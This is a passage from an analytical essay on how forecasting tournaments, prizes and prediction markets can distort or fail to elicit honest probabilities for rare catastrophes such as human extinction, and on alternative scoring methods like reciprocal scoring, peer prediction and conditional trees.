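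Pooling works only if skill at forecasting the smaller events carries over to the unprecedented one, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does. The 1988 and 1997 forecasts partly support that doubt, since expertise helped with nuclear weapons but not with borders. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that non-specialists underestimate how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon, while forecasting border disputes requires less technical knowledge. Daniel Treisman, another commentator, argues that expertise helps most when events follow patterns that are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. Nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe would fit that description. Tetlock and colleagues ask whether their best forecasters were adapted to ordinary conditions, and therefore more likely to be surprised by extreme events.

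How far forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another may depend on why a forecaster goes wrong. Someone who rounds every small probability down to zero will probably do so for both bank failures and human extinction, and a tournament that pools questions across subjects could expose that habit. But two people with equally good records on bank failures may still disagree about AI because one expects it to advance much faster, and their records wouldn't show which of them is right.

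Researchers could test whether forecasting skill carries over from one type of rare event to another by ranking forecasters on the first type and checking whether the ranking holds for the second. They would need enough events of both types, or roughly twice as much data. The test would only work for events that happen often enough to rank forecasters on, so it could not directly show whether skill extends to a catastrophe that has never happened.

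## How can prizes and markets reward understating a catastrophe?

Organisers usually attract forecasters with prizes. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters whose pay rises and falls with their score do best by reporting what they believe. But Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that hardly anyone outside experimental labs pays forecasters that way. Most real contests rank the forecasters and reward only those at the top. A forecaster who wants to finish first should therefore maximise the chance of beating everyone else, even if that makes their average score slightly worse.

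### Reporting zero to win

Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance, in a contest where the better score wins. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so expects a 20% chance of winning. Reporting more than 90% would raise that to 80%, because the first forecaster would then win if the event happens. With rare disasters, the same incentive rewards understating the risk. A forecaster who believes the chance is 2%, facing a rival who reports 1%, expects a 2% chance of winning with an honest report and a 98% chance with any report below 1%.

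A hypothetical contest has 20 independent questions, each about a disaster with a true probability of 2%. One contestant reports 2% every time and another reports zero.

| Disasters that occur | Chance | Total Brier score, always 2% | Total Brier score, always 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.008 | 0 |
| One | 27% | 0.968 | 1 |
| Two or more | 6% | 1.93 or more | 2 or more |

The honest contestant has the better expected total (0.392 against 0.400, where lower is better), but the one who reports zero wins two times out of three. The log score doesn't help here, because if only first place pays, a score of minus infinity is no worse than second place.

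If everyone reports zero, though, the incentive can reverse. Four contestants who all report zero always tie, so each has a 25% chance of the prize. One who switches to an honest 2% wins outright if at least one disaster occurs, which has a 33% chance. First-place prizes therefore reward differing from the other contestants, and they reward understatement mainly when the others are honest.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to measure how much forecasters could gain by distorting their forecasts. In one, a perfect forecaster competed with 30 others on five questions about quantities. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time when deliberately distorting two of them. Another simulation used ten yes-or-no questions. Skilled forecasters who took their forecast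 nearest 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% reached the top five most often. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached it less often than unskilled ones, who sometimes got lucky.

Sempere and Lawsen found that forecasters were much less tempted to distort their answer to a question about a quantity once a tournament had about ten questions. But even with many questions, a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by moving towards everyone else's forecasts, which makes an upset less likely, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. In their example, one forecaster knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while the others know nothing and say 50%. With at least 32 questions, the informed forecaster does better by reporting 30% and 70% than by staying close to the truth. Monroe and colleagues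 also prove that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they could win and neither can predict the other's score well.

The title of superforecaster can distort forecasts in the same way money does. Sempere and Lawsen note that Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the top 2% of users on its site, Good Judgment Open, and that the title carries prestige and helps careers.

### Replacing the winner with a lottery

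Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can guarantee that honesty is strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They propose a lottery in which a better score raises a forecaster's chance of winning. With two forecasters and one question, each starts with a 50% chance of the prize, and the chance of the one with the better Brier score rises by half the difference between their scores. Each forecaster's chance of winning then works like a proper scoring rule, so honesty is again the best strategy.

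For rare events, though, the lottery barely rewards skill. A forecaster who correctly says 2% has a 50.02% chance of beating a rival who says zero. Witkowski and colleagues have a second method for independent questions, which holds one lottery per question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, it almost always picks the better forecaster. But with a 50.02% chance in each lottery, the better forecaster would need about 25 million questions for an expected lead of two standard errors. A scoring rule with more weight on small probabilities would reduce that number.

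### What the platforms have changed

Sempere and Lawsen criticised Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. Metaculus has since changed how it divides prize money. Its older method used the exponential of a forecaster's total score, which turned modest leads into very large shares. Since March 2024, each forecaster's share has been proportional to the square of their total Peer score, which compares their log scores with those of other forecasters. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. In *New Tournament Scoring*, a post on the Metaculus site, Sylvain applied both methods to past tournaments. On average, the new method reduced the winner's share from 41% of the money to 21% and raised the top ten's share from 61% to 73%.

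Metaculus calls the new method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, but 20 questions about rare disasters are not enough. Suppose everyone reports an honest 2% except one forecaster, who reports 0.1%, the lowest probability that Metaculus accepts. There is a 67% chance that no disaster occurs, in which case that forecaster ends with about +38 points, everyone else ends slightly below zero, and the understater takes the whole prize. Understating doesn't help in a mixed tournament. A forecaster who already had 600 points from everyday questions would lower their expected squared score by about 16% by understating the probabilities of the 20 disasters.

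Cultivate Labs built Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, which later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative and has now closed. A Cultivate Labs developer who posts as BenRoesch replied to Sempere and Lawsen that he regularly worried about prizes creating perverse incentives. He wrote that the company had tried lottery prizes, which "seemed somewhat helpful".

Another flaw rewarded overstatement. In 2021 Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question stayed open. If an event happened early, the question closed and the first few days counted as the whole period. If it never happened, the same days were a small part of a long average. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening after two weeks and no chance after that, on a question lasting a year. The best forecast for the first two weeks was 74%. They warn that a question about nuclear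 war, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, could have had this flaw "in full force". Their formula implies that a forecaster who saw a 1% chance of war on the first day of a two-year question, and none later, should have reported about 88%. (They give 99.86%, apparently through an arithmetic slip.)

Good Judgment said that it already knew about the problem and that the private platform its superforecasters use has a proper scoring rule. Metaculus avoids the flaw by giving every forecaster a score of zero for the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date.

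Judging forecasters by their average score can also discourage them from answering questions about catastrophes. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance, a forecaster who knows that the event is impossible can beat the crowd by only a few thousandths of a point. Sempere and Lawsen write that good forecasters beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so answering this question would hurt their average. Using total scores removes the problem, because even a tiny gain improves the total.

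### Scores that only survivors collect

Extinction distorts incentives even without a contest. Let S(q, 0) be the score for reporting q when humanity survives, and S(q, 1) the score when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes extinction has probability p, and who can collect only if humanity survives, has an expected score of

(1 − p) S(q, 0).

The belief p affects the size of this expression but not which report is best. For any reasonable rule, the best report is q = 0, whether the forecaster thinks the probability is 1% or 90%. Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened does the opposite and rewards a report of 100%.

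A lesser catastrophe might leave some chance of payment. Suppose the forecaster expects to collect in a fraction s of the worlds where the catastrophe happens. The expected score becomes

(1 − p) S(q, 0) + sp S(q, 1).

This amounts to counting each catastrophe s times as much as a non-event, so the best report under a strictly proper rule follows the same formula as when disasters count extra:

q = sp / (1 − p + sp).

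The forecaster does best by multiplying their true odds by s. If they believe the probability is 3% and s = 0.1, their best report is about 0.3%.

| Belief | Best report, s = 0.5 | Best report, s = 0.1 | Best report, s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

The fraction s can be small even if most people survive. For a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, the threshold on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, a forecaster might put their chance of surviving at 90% and the chance that the organiser still exists and pays at 50%, and expect money to be worth half as much as before. Multiplying these gives s = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. A forecaster who believed the catastrophe had a 2% probability would then do best to report about 0.5%.

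These calculations show how rewards could distort forecasts, but they don't show why any actual group gave low probabilities, since people may report low numbers because they believe them. Organisers can avoid the problem by scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome, for example with reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting another skilled group's forecasts.

### Betting on the end of the world

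Prediction markets also have this problem, because a "yes" share in human extinction can never pay anyone. Its price should therefore be close to zero however likely traders think extinction is.

The bias also affects markets on events that are merely linked to extinction. Suppose traders think there is a 5% chance that an AI system escapes its developers' control by 2035, and that half of such escapes would kill everyone before the market could pay. "Yes" shares then pay in 2.5% of cases, "no" shares pay in 95%, and in the remaining 2.5% nobody is left to care. The fair price of a "yes" share is 2.5/97.5, or about 2.6 cents, roughly half the true probability. In general, the price reflects the probability of the event given that the traders survive:

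P(event) × (1 − P(extinction, given the event)) / (1 − P(extinction)).

Events that make extinction less likely are overpriced for the same reason. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance overall but only a 5% chance if countries sign a safety treaty. If the chance of signing is 40%, a contract that pays $1 if they sign should trade at about 42 cents. The bias disappears if extinction would come only after the market had settled, because traders could still collect their winnings.

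Stuart Armstrong thinks the market's failure to discipline traders is a bigger problem than the difficulty of collecting winnings after a catastrophe. In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, he argues that people who overestimate the probability of a catastrophe and bet on it gradually lose their money, whereas those who underestimate it suffer only if it happens. He suggests markets on near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war between nuclear powers, or a biotechnology accident. People survive these events and they happen repeatedly, so traders would lose money for both kinds of mistake. Someone would still have to judge, without a market price to settle it, how often a near miss turns into a catastrophe.

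The economist Robin Hanson wanted an asset that would keep its value until just before a catastrophe, so in *Refuge Markets* he proposed trading tickets that entitle the holder to a place in a disaster shelter. If disaster comes to seem more likely, ticket prices should rise, and holders can sell at a profit before it strikes. Hanson hoped the prices would also show which policies make a disaster more or less likely. In a follow-up, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, he considered comparing shelter tickets with tickets for holiday resorts. He argued that the prices would be useful as long as shelters had a substantial chance of honouring their tickets and that chance didn't depend much on the policy under study.

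A reader replied that inferring the probability of the world's end from such a price is much harder than Hanson suggested. One difficulty is that the price depends on how well the shelter would work. A 2% chance of a disaster with a 25% chance of survival in the shelter adds as much to a ticket's value as a 1% chance of a disaster with a 50% chance of survival. The risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill people in shelters too would add nothing to the price.

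*Bets on an Extreme Future*, a post about the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. For example, a contract could pay out in 2030 according to the market price then of a bet on catastrophe by 2050. Traders could collect without waiting for the catastrophe, but if survivorship still held the price down in 2030, the contract's payout would be too low as well.

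### Bets that the optimist pays in advance

Two people can get around the problem by having the optimist pay first, as the economist Bryan Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. The pessimist can spend the money in the meantime and pays back more than they received if the world doesn't end. In January 2017, Caplan gave the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humans are still living on the Earth's surface on January 1, 2030. In a second bet, Caplan later paid Greg Colbourn $250 against an inflation-adjusted $500.

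The terms are even odds only for a pessimist who values money in 2030 as much as money in 2017. That person would break even with a 50% chance that the world ends. Discounting the future by 2% a year lowers the break-even probability to 35%, and discounting it by 5% a year lowers it to 6%.

The option of borrowing from a bank makes the bet even less informative. Doubling $100 in 13 years amounts to paying 5.5% interest a year above inflation. A pessimist who could borrow from a bank at a lower rate should do that instead, whatever they believe, since nobody would repay a bank after the end of the world either. Commenters at Econlib (2017), the site where Caplan then blogged, raised similar doubts. One described the wager as a bet that both sides would remember to settle it, that real interest rates would stay low, and that the world wouldn't end. Another thought it was weak evidence of either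 man's beliefs, partly because Yudkowsky clearly hoped to lose.

### Waiting until 2100

Long waits can have the opposite effect and leave the price of a bet on catastrophe too high. Suppose a "yes" share in a catastrophe by 2100 costs 3 cents, and a trader is certain it won't happen. The trader can buy a "no" share for 97 cents and collect a dollar 74 years later, a return of about 0.04% a year.

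The table shows how the problem grows, assuming the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the market pays no interest. The last column gives the "yes" price above which buying "no" is worthwhile for a trader who is certain the event won't happen.

| Market ends | Annual return on a "no" share bought at 97 cents | "Yes" price needed to attract the trader |
|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 3.1% | 4 cents |
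| End of 2030 | 0.8% | 15 cents |
| End of 2050 | 0.13% | 61 cents |
| End of 2100 | 0.04% | 95 cents |

A few enthusiasts could therefore push up the price of a distant catastrophe, and few people would have a financial reason to correct them. This weakens Armstrong's point that pessimists gradually lose their money, because they lose it only when bets settle. An extinction market for 2100 combines both biases. Buyers of "yes" can never collect, and buyers of "no" could earn far more elsewhere, so we can infer little about what anyone believes from a price of 3 cents.

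Paying interest on traders' stakes would help, and lending them money would too. But with lending, a ranking by profit would depend heavily on the interest rate, according to *Forecasting rules and their flaws*, a short post comparing ways to rank forecasters.

Tournaments without money have a version of this problem too. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading CSET-Foretell forecaster on whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against a big technology company within four years. A "yes" could come at any time and earn many points, while a "no" would probably come only years later, when the forecaster "wouldn't care" about the score. This incentive favours overstating the probability of any disaster that could happen early. The organiser also may not last. RAND's archive lists 409 published questions but only 298 scored ones.

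### Warnings that work

Forecasts of catastrophe can also change what happens, so the forecast that saves the most lives may not be the most accurate one. Sempere and Lawsen note that different forecasts about Ebola could lead to different responses and so to different numbers of deaths.

Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 1% chance if it acts, and the government acts on any forecast above 5%. A forecaster reports 10%, the government acts, and the disaster doesn't happen. The forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.01, while a sceptic who said 1% gets 0.0001 and looks more accurate, since lower scores are better. If the government had relied on the sceptic's forecast, it would not have acted, and the risk would have stayed at 10%.

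In this example, no single number is an honest forecast, because the risk falls to 1% if the forecaster says 10% and stays at 10% if the forecaster says 1%. The expected Brier score is 0.018 for saying 10% and 0.098 for saying 1%, so a forecaster whose pay depends only on their own score should still give the warning. The best report is just above 5%, which is high enough to trigger action but as close as possible to the 1% risk that remains. The incentive to stay quiet comes from ranking forecasters against each other. Once the warning has lowered the risk to 1%, the sceptic has a 99% chance of ranking above the person who gave it.

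Forecasters score better when outcomes are predictable, whether or not those outcomes are good. If an influential forecaster announces that a weak bank is certain to fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The forecaster would then get a perfect Brier score of 0, while an honest forecast of 10% that caused no panic would have an expected score of 0.09.

An organiser could ask for two forecasts, one of the risk if the government acts and one of the risk if it doesn't. But only one of those conditions will come true. A forecaster who wants the government to act can claim that inaction would mean a 50% risk, and nobody can score that claim if the government acts.

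A company can give an adviser a fixed share of its profits, so that the adviser gains from good decisions instead of predictable ones. Every forecaster already has a stake in avoiding extinction, which is a reason to warn people about a real danger but doesn't reward getting the probability right.

### Do forecasters follow these incentives?

Forecasters may care more about the truth, or about their reputation, than about small gains in score. If forecasters can collect rewards only if they survive, someone who believes a catastrophe has a 3% chance and reports zero improves their expected Brier score by 0.0009. That is less than a tenth of what they would lose by reporting a 70% chance of rain as 60%, so a mild dislike of lying would be enough to keep them honest. The temptation is stronger under the log score, where reporting zero gains them 0.030, more than the 0.022 they would lose on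 the rain forecast.

Some evidence suggests that forecasters have motives besides scores and prizes. Sempere and Lawsen observe that many spend long hours forecasting, mostly unpaid. They describe Metaculus and Good Judgment Open as healthy communities that frown on people who pursue a good score at others' expense. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on 60% of the questions they answered, even though sharing information helps competitors. But the other nine commented on 0.7% to 21%, and one top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes.

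The clearest case of someone following the incentives is Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. Witkowski and colleagues recount that he modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Incentives can also distort forecasts without anyone planning to exploit them. Forecasters may learn bad habits from the scores a flawed rule gives them, or those who happen to forecast in the way it rewards may rank highest. Sempere and Lawsen suspect something like this happened on a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's early probabilities seemed too high, as the site's flawed scoring would encourage, though they doubt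 that anyone exploited the scoring deliberately. Since this is only one question, the crowd may simply have misjudged it.

Reputation doesn't always favour honesty either. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a high rank may be worth more to a forecaster than the prize money, and that forecasters who enter many contests can advertise only their best results. Like money, reputation can only reward forecasters who survive. If humanity survives past 2030, Caplan will get the credit as well as the $200, but if Yudkowsky is right, he won't be alive to get any credit. Yudkowsky, Hinton and Hubinger still warn about extinction in public, and their warnings earn them respect from some people and ridicule from others long before anyone can check the forecasts. To find out how much prizes matter, an organiser could randomly assign forecasters to rank-based prizes or a lottery and compare their answers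 to the same questions.

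## Can forecasters be scored on questions that may never resolve?

A proper scoring rule can work even if the organiser will probably never check the answer. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of asking forecasters whether ten studies would replicate. If the organiser can afford to repeat only one study and picks it at random, everyone's expected reward shrinks by the same factor, so honesty is still the best strategy. This doesn't help with extinction, because the answer determines whether anyone is left to check. Organisers have to score such forecasts against something other than the final outcome.

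### Predicting another group's forecasts

One substitute for the outcome is the opinion of other skilled forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose the following procedure:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two groups that cannot communicate.
2. Members of each group research the question, discuss it among themselves and submit individual forecasts.
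3. The organiser works out each group's median forecast.
4. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median.

The organiser can pay everyone within days, even for a question about 2100. If forecasters know only that the other group is skilled and trying to be accurate, their best guess at that group's median forecast should be their best guess at the truth.

For rare events, scoring forecasters against another group's median also removes the luck of whether a disaster happens. If the other group's median is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% has a squared error of zero, and one who says 0.1% has a squared error of 0.000081. That is the expected loss from misreporting under the Brier score, with the group's median in place of the forecaster's belief. Separating these two forecasters by outcomes would take about 1,960 questions, but this method needs only one.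 However, the best score goes to whoever came closest to the group's opinion, which may be wrong.

### Why not all say zero?

Karger and colleagues illustrate the main danger with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If they all say zero, nobody can gain by switching alone, because the answers would no longer match. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. Agreeing on 100 million or 500 million is also an equilibrium, but the prize is the same in every case, so the rules don't reward the extra work.

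To remove the bad equilibria, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one forecaster will. They also assume everyone expects serious modelling to give the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modelling themselves.

This argument relies on the all-or-nothing prize. In the actual method, forecasters try to match a median, and one Anna in a group of 50 can't change it. If the other 49 members of each group say zero, both medians are zero, and everyone except the two Annas gets the top reward.

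A second model in the paper handles this better by assuming that every forecaster cares at least a little about being right. The best report is then a weighted average of the forecaster's own belief and the forecast they expect from others. Suppose everyone believes 2% and gives that belief a tenth of the weight. If they expected others to say zero, they would each say 0.2%. But anyone who expected others to say 0.2% would say 0.38%, and repeating this reasoning moves the forecast toward 2%, the only stable answer.

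Both models assume that forecasters who work hard will reach similar conclusions, or at least that their errors will cancel out. This assumption is doubtful for AI risk. In the XPT, which used reciprocal scoring for its long-term questions, AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction.

### A test on ordinary questions

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants forecast ten quantities for June 30, such as new COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. For each quantity they gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, including a middle estimate that they thought the result had an even chance of exceeding.

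The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts best matched the outcomes won $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes went to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group had a lottery for the prizes.

| Group | Participants | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, all five percentiles |
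|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

These errors are standardised so that zero is the control group's average and lower is better. On the middle estimate, the reciprocal and Brier groups were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On all five percentiles, the reciprocal group was slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03).

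That second comparison is hard to interpret because the measure isn't proper. It adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, so it penalises people for admitting uncertainty. In the paper's example, a forecaster who gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees as the five percentiles scores 1,125 when the temperature is 75. Someone who wrote 80 five times would have scored 125. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, which may explain some of its advantage.

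The study shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as scoring against outcomes. It doesn't test tiny probabilities, because the questions were about ordinary quantities less than a month ahead, and the most extreme forecasts were for 5% chances.

It also avoided the problem of everyone saying zero. Lehmann points out that participants predicted a separate panel, not a similar group that was also predicting them. The superforecasters on that panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so they had no reason to settle on an easy answer. The participants did not predict the panel especially well. Their median forecast for new COVID-19 cases in India was about 122,000, close to the Brier group's 118,000, while the superforecasters' median was 75,000. They seem to have mostly forecast the outcome and hoped the panel would agree.

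Lehmann describes an experiment by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2025) on low-probability events, which are closer to rare catastrophes. It tested proxy scoring, a similar method that scores each person against a combination of everyone's forecasts. Proxy scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than offering no incentive did, and worked about as well as the Brier score.

### Private warnings

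Paying people to agree can also lead them to hide what they know. In Lehmann's example, two players see the same picture and win if they give it the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should just write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

The same applies to evidence of danger. Suppose both groups would give a disaster a 1% chance, but one forecaster has seen evidence that justifies 5%. If the other group lacks that evidence, its median will be 1%, so the forecaster scores highest by reporting 1%.

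Karger and colleagues reply that large groups whose members share information freely will rarely miss anything useful. Their example is an article in an uncommon language. If each of the 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

The reply depends heavily on that 10%. The table shows the best report for the forecaster who believes the probability is 5%, assuming the other group's median rises from 1% to 5% if even one member finds the evidence.

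| Chance that each person finds the evidence | Chance that all 50 miss it | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 4.98% |
| 1% | 61% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 1.2% |

An article anyone could find might belong in the first row, but a confidential test result at an AI company belongs in the last. Even the table is optimistic, because whoever finds the evidence still has to convince about half of their group before the median moves much.

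In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters to predict US deaths from COVID-19 and how various policies would change them. In an anonymous survey completed by 19 forecasters, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though they put the average difference at only 15%. Three forecasters said they had not reported their true beliefs partly because they had private information, and seven said they had treated their own team's median, even if inaccurate, as a good guide to the other team's.

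Karger and colleagues also suggest choosing forecasters with strong records, so that each group has less reason to expect bias from the other. They would require visible contributions to discussions to discourage laziness, and keep team members anonymous to make it harder for friends on opposite teams to coordinate.

### Shared blind spots

If both groups make the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards them for it. The COVID-19 study is a partial example. The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for the estimated effects on deaths in 2020. In August 2020, the forecasters' median estimate for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and they gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By September 29, 2021, the US had already reported almost 317,000 deaths for that year. A forecaster who had predicted such a high toll would have earned less for disagreeing with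 the other team.

The miss shows that agreement between skilled teams is weak evidence that their tail estimates are right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede in *Improving judgments of existential risk* that agreement "is no guarantee of truth" and may reflect shared misconceptions. But one miss doesn't show that reciprocal scoring made the forecasts worse, since forecasters paid for accuracy might have been just as surprised.

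Forecasters may also agree because they have read the same sources. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* notes that forecasters could match a leading study of COVID-19 policies by finding it and repeating its results. Similarly, both groups could copy their extinction forecasts from a few well-known published estimates.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose an exercise called Blindspot Spotting, in which each team predicts where the other thinks forecasters are most likely to be caught off guard. This might bring neglected dangers into the discussion, but the teams would still be judging each other. A stronger check would be to collect both ordinary and reciprocal forecasts on questions that will resolve, and see whether the reciprocal forecasts stay accurate over longer time horizons. Karger and his colleagues hypothesize that reciprocal scoring will slow the loss of accuracy because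 it gives people feedback quickly.

### Other substitutes for the outcome

The alternatives to reciprocal scoring each require a different assumption.

| Method | What replaces the final outcome | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | Another person's answer | The organiser knows how people's evidence is related |
| Bayesian truth serum | How popular people expected an answer to be | People treat their own view as evidence about what others think |
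| Self-resolving market | The last trader's forecast | Traders start from the same beliefs and have independent evidence |
| Conditional tree | Earlier events | Those events are good guides to the catastrophe |
| Time-to-event score | Whether the event has happened yet | Accuracy so far is a guide to accuracy later |

Peer prediction scores people on how well their answers predict someone else's. Suppose an organiser asks forecasters whether they have seen a warning sign of a disaster. Someone who has seen one should think there is a 30% chance that a randomly chosen colleague has too, and someone who hasn't should think 10%. The organiser converts each "yes" into a 30% forecast that the colleague will say yes, and each "no" into a 10% forecast, then applies the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who has seen a sign expects a score of 0.21 for saying yes and 0.25 for saying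 no, and so does better by answering honestly.

Scoring a forecaster against a colleague's answer works only if the colleague is honest. If everyone else always says "no", a truthful "yes" gets a worse score (0.09) than another "no" (0.01). Organisers can reduce the reward for everyone giving the same uninformative answer by comparing answers across many similar questions, but there is only one question about human extinction.

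In Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of forecasters say a risk is above 1%, but the typical prediction was that 15% would. Their answers score ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, while the majority's answers score ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. People also earn points for predicting the distribution of answers well.

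Some methods reward answers that are surprisingly popular, meaning more common than participants predicted, so a minority with private evidence can outscore the majority. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so each person expects their honest answer to be surprisingly popular. But a false rumour can be surprisingly popular too. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this general kind and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The evidence that they improve honesty is limited and generally weak, partly because most of them are too complicated for participants to understand.

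### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can resolve without a known outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and enter their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed probability of closing. If that probability is 2%, for example, the market will have 50 traders on average. Once it closes, the market treats the last forecast as the truth, and the other traders earn money if they moved the price towards it.

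If a trader changes the forecast from a to b and the final forecast is r, the payment is

r ln(b/a) + (1 − r) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

This is how much the trader improved the expected log score, treating r as the true probability. A trader who raises the forecast from 1% to 3% earns 0.036 if the final forecast is 5%, but loses 0.009 if it is 1%. Traders earn nothing by all repeating the same forecast.

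The last few traders get a flat fee, because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final trader. Earlier traders have less influence on the final trader, who will also have learned from everyone in between.

This design handles private warnings better than reciprocal scoring does. Someone with evidence of danger can raise the forecast, and later traders can infer from the jump that this person has evidence. This works only if traders start from the same beliefs, are perfectly rational and know that the others are too. Their evidence must also be independent given the true answer. If they have all read the same mistaken report, the final forecast will repeat its mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues also warn that tail probabilities may be hard to elicit when outcomes have fat tails.

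Astral Codex Ten describes a slower version that uses a chain of markets. Traders in each market bet on the price of the next one five years later, and traders in the last market bet on the outcome itself.

### Early indicators

Forecasters can also be scored on earlier events that would change the probability of a catastrophe. A conditional tree shows how these events connect to the catastrophe. In an example from *Improving judgments of existential risk*, the first branch is whether AI scores above 70% on a programming test by 2030. The next is whether the world economy grows by more than 15% a year by 2045, and the last is whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070.

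To choose good indicators, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest an "Evidence Ratio". They ask a panel for the probability of the catastrophe if the indicator occurs and if it doesn't. They then divide the gap between the two average answers by the typical disagreement among panelists in each case, with a small constant to prevent division by zero. If the averages are 13% and 1%, and the standard deviation in each case is 4 percentage points, the ratio is about 3. For an irrelevant indicator, such as whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series, it should be close to zero.

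The indicator also has to be reasonably likely. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but it is so improbable that asking about it would seldom be informative. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but would barely change the risk. The most useful questions are about events between these two in both likelihood and effect on the risk.

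In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried the method on the AI risk debate with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists. A public Metaculus question series based on that study, also called *Conditional Trees* (2024), asks whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Users can also forecast the four indicators the study found most informative, and estimate the extinction risk with and without each one.

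Scores on these indicators can show who understands the near future, but not who is right about the link to extinction. Suppose two forecasters both give an indicator a 50% chance of occurring. One thinks the risk of catastrophe is 13% if it occurs and 1% if it doesn't, and the other thinks the risk is 1% either way. Their overall estimates are 7% and 1%, yet they get the same score when the indicator resolves. The Evidence Ratio can't settle their dispute either, because it measures what the panel believes about the link, and a panel with a shared but mistaken theory could produce a high ratio.

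### When the event has not happened yet

If forecasters predict when a catastrophe will happen, an organiser can start scoring them long before 2100. Each forecaster gives the probability that it will have happened by each date. Statisticians call data right-censored when observation stops before the event occurs, so we know only that it has not happened yet.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show how to score such forecasts up to a fixed cut-off. One method is the threshold-weighted CRPS, with time in place of the amount of damage. It adds up the Brier scores for "will it have happened by this date?" over every date until the cut-off. Suppose one forecaster's probability of a disaster rises by 1 percentage point a year and another's by 0.1 points. With a ten-year cut-off, these are their scores:

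| Forecast | No disaster within ten years | Disaster after five years |
|---|---|---|
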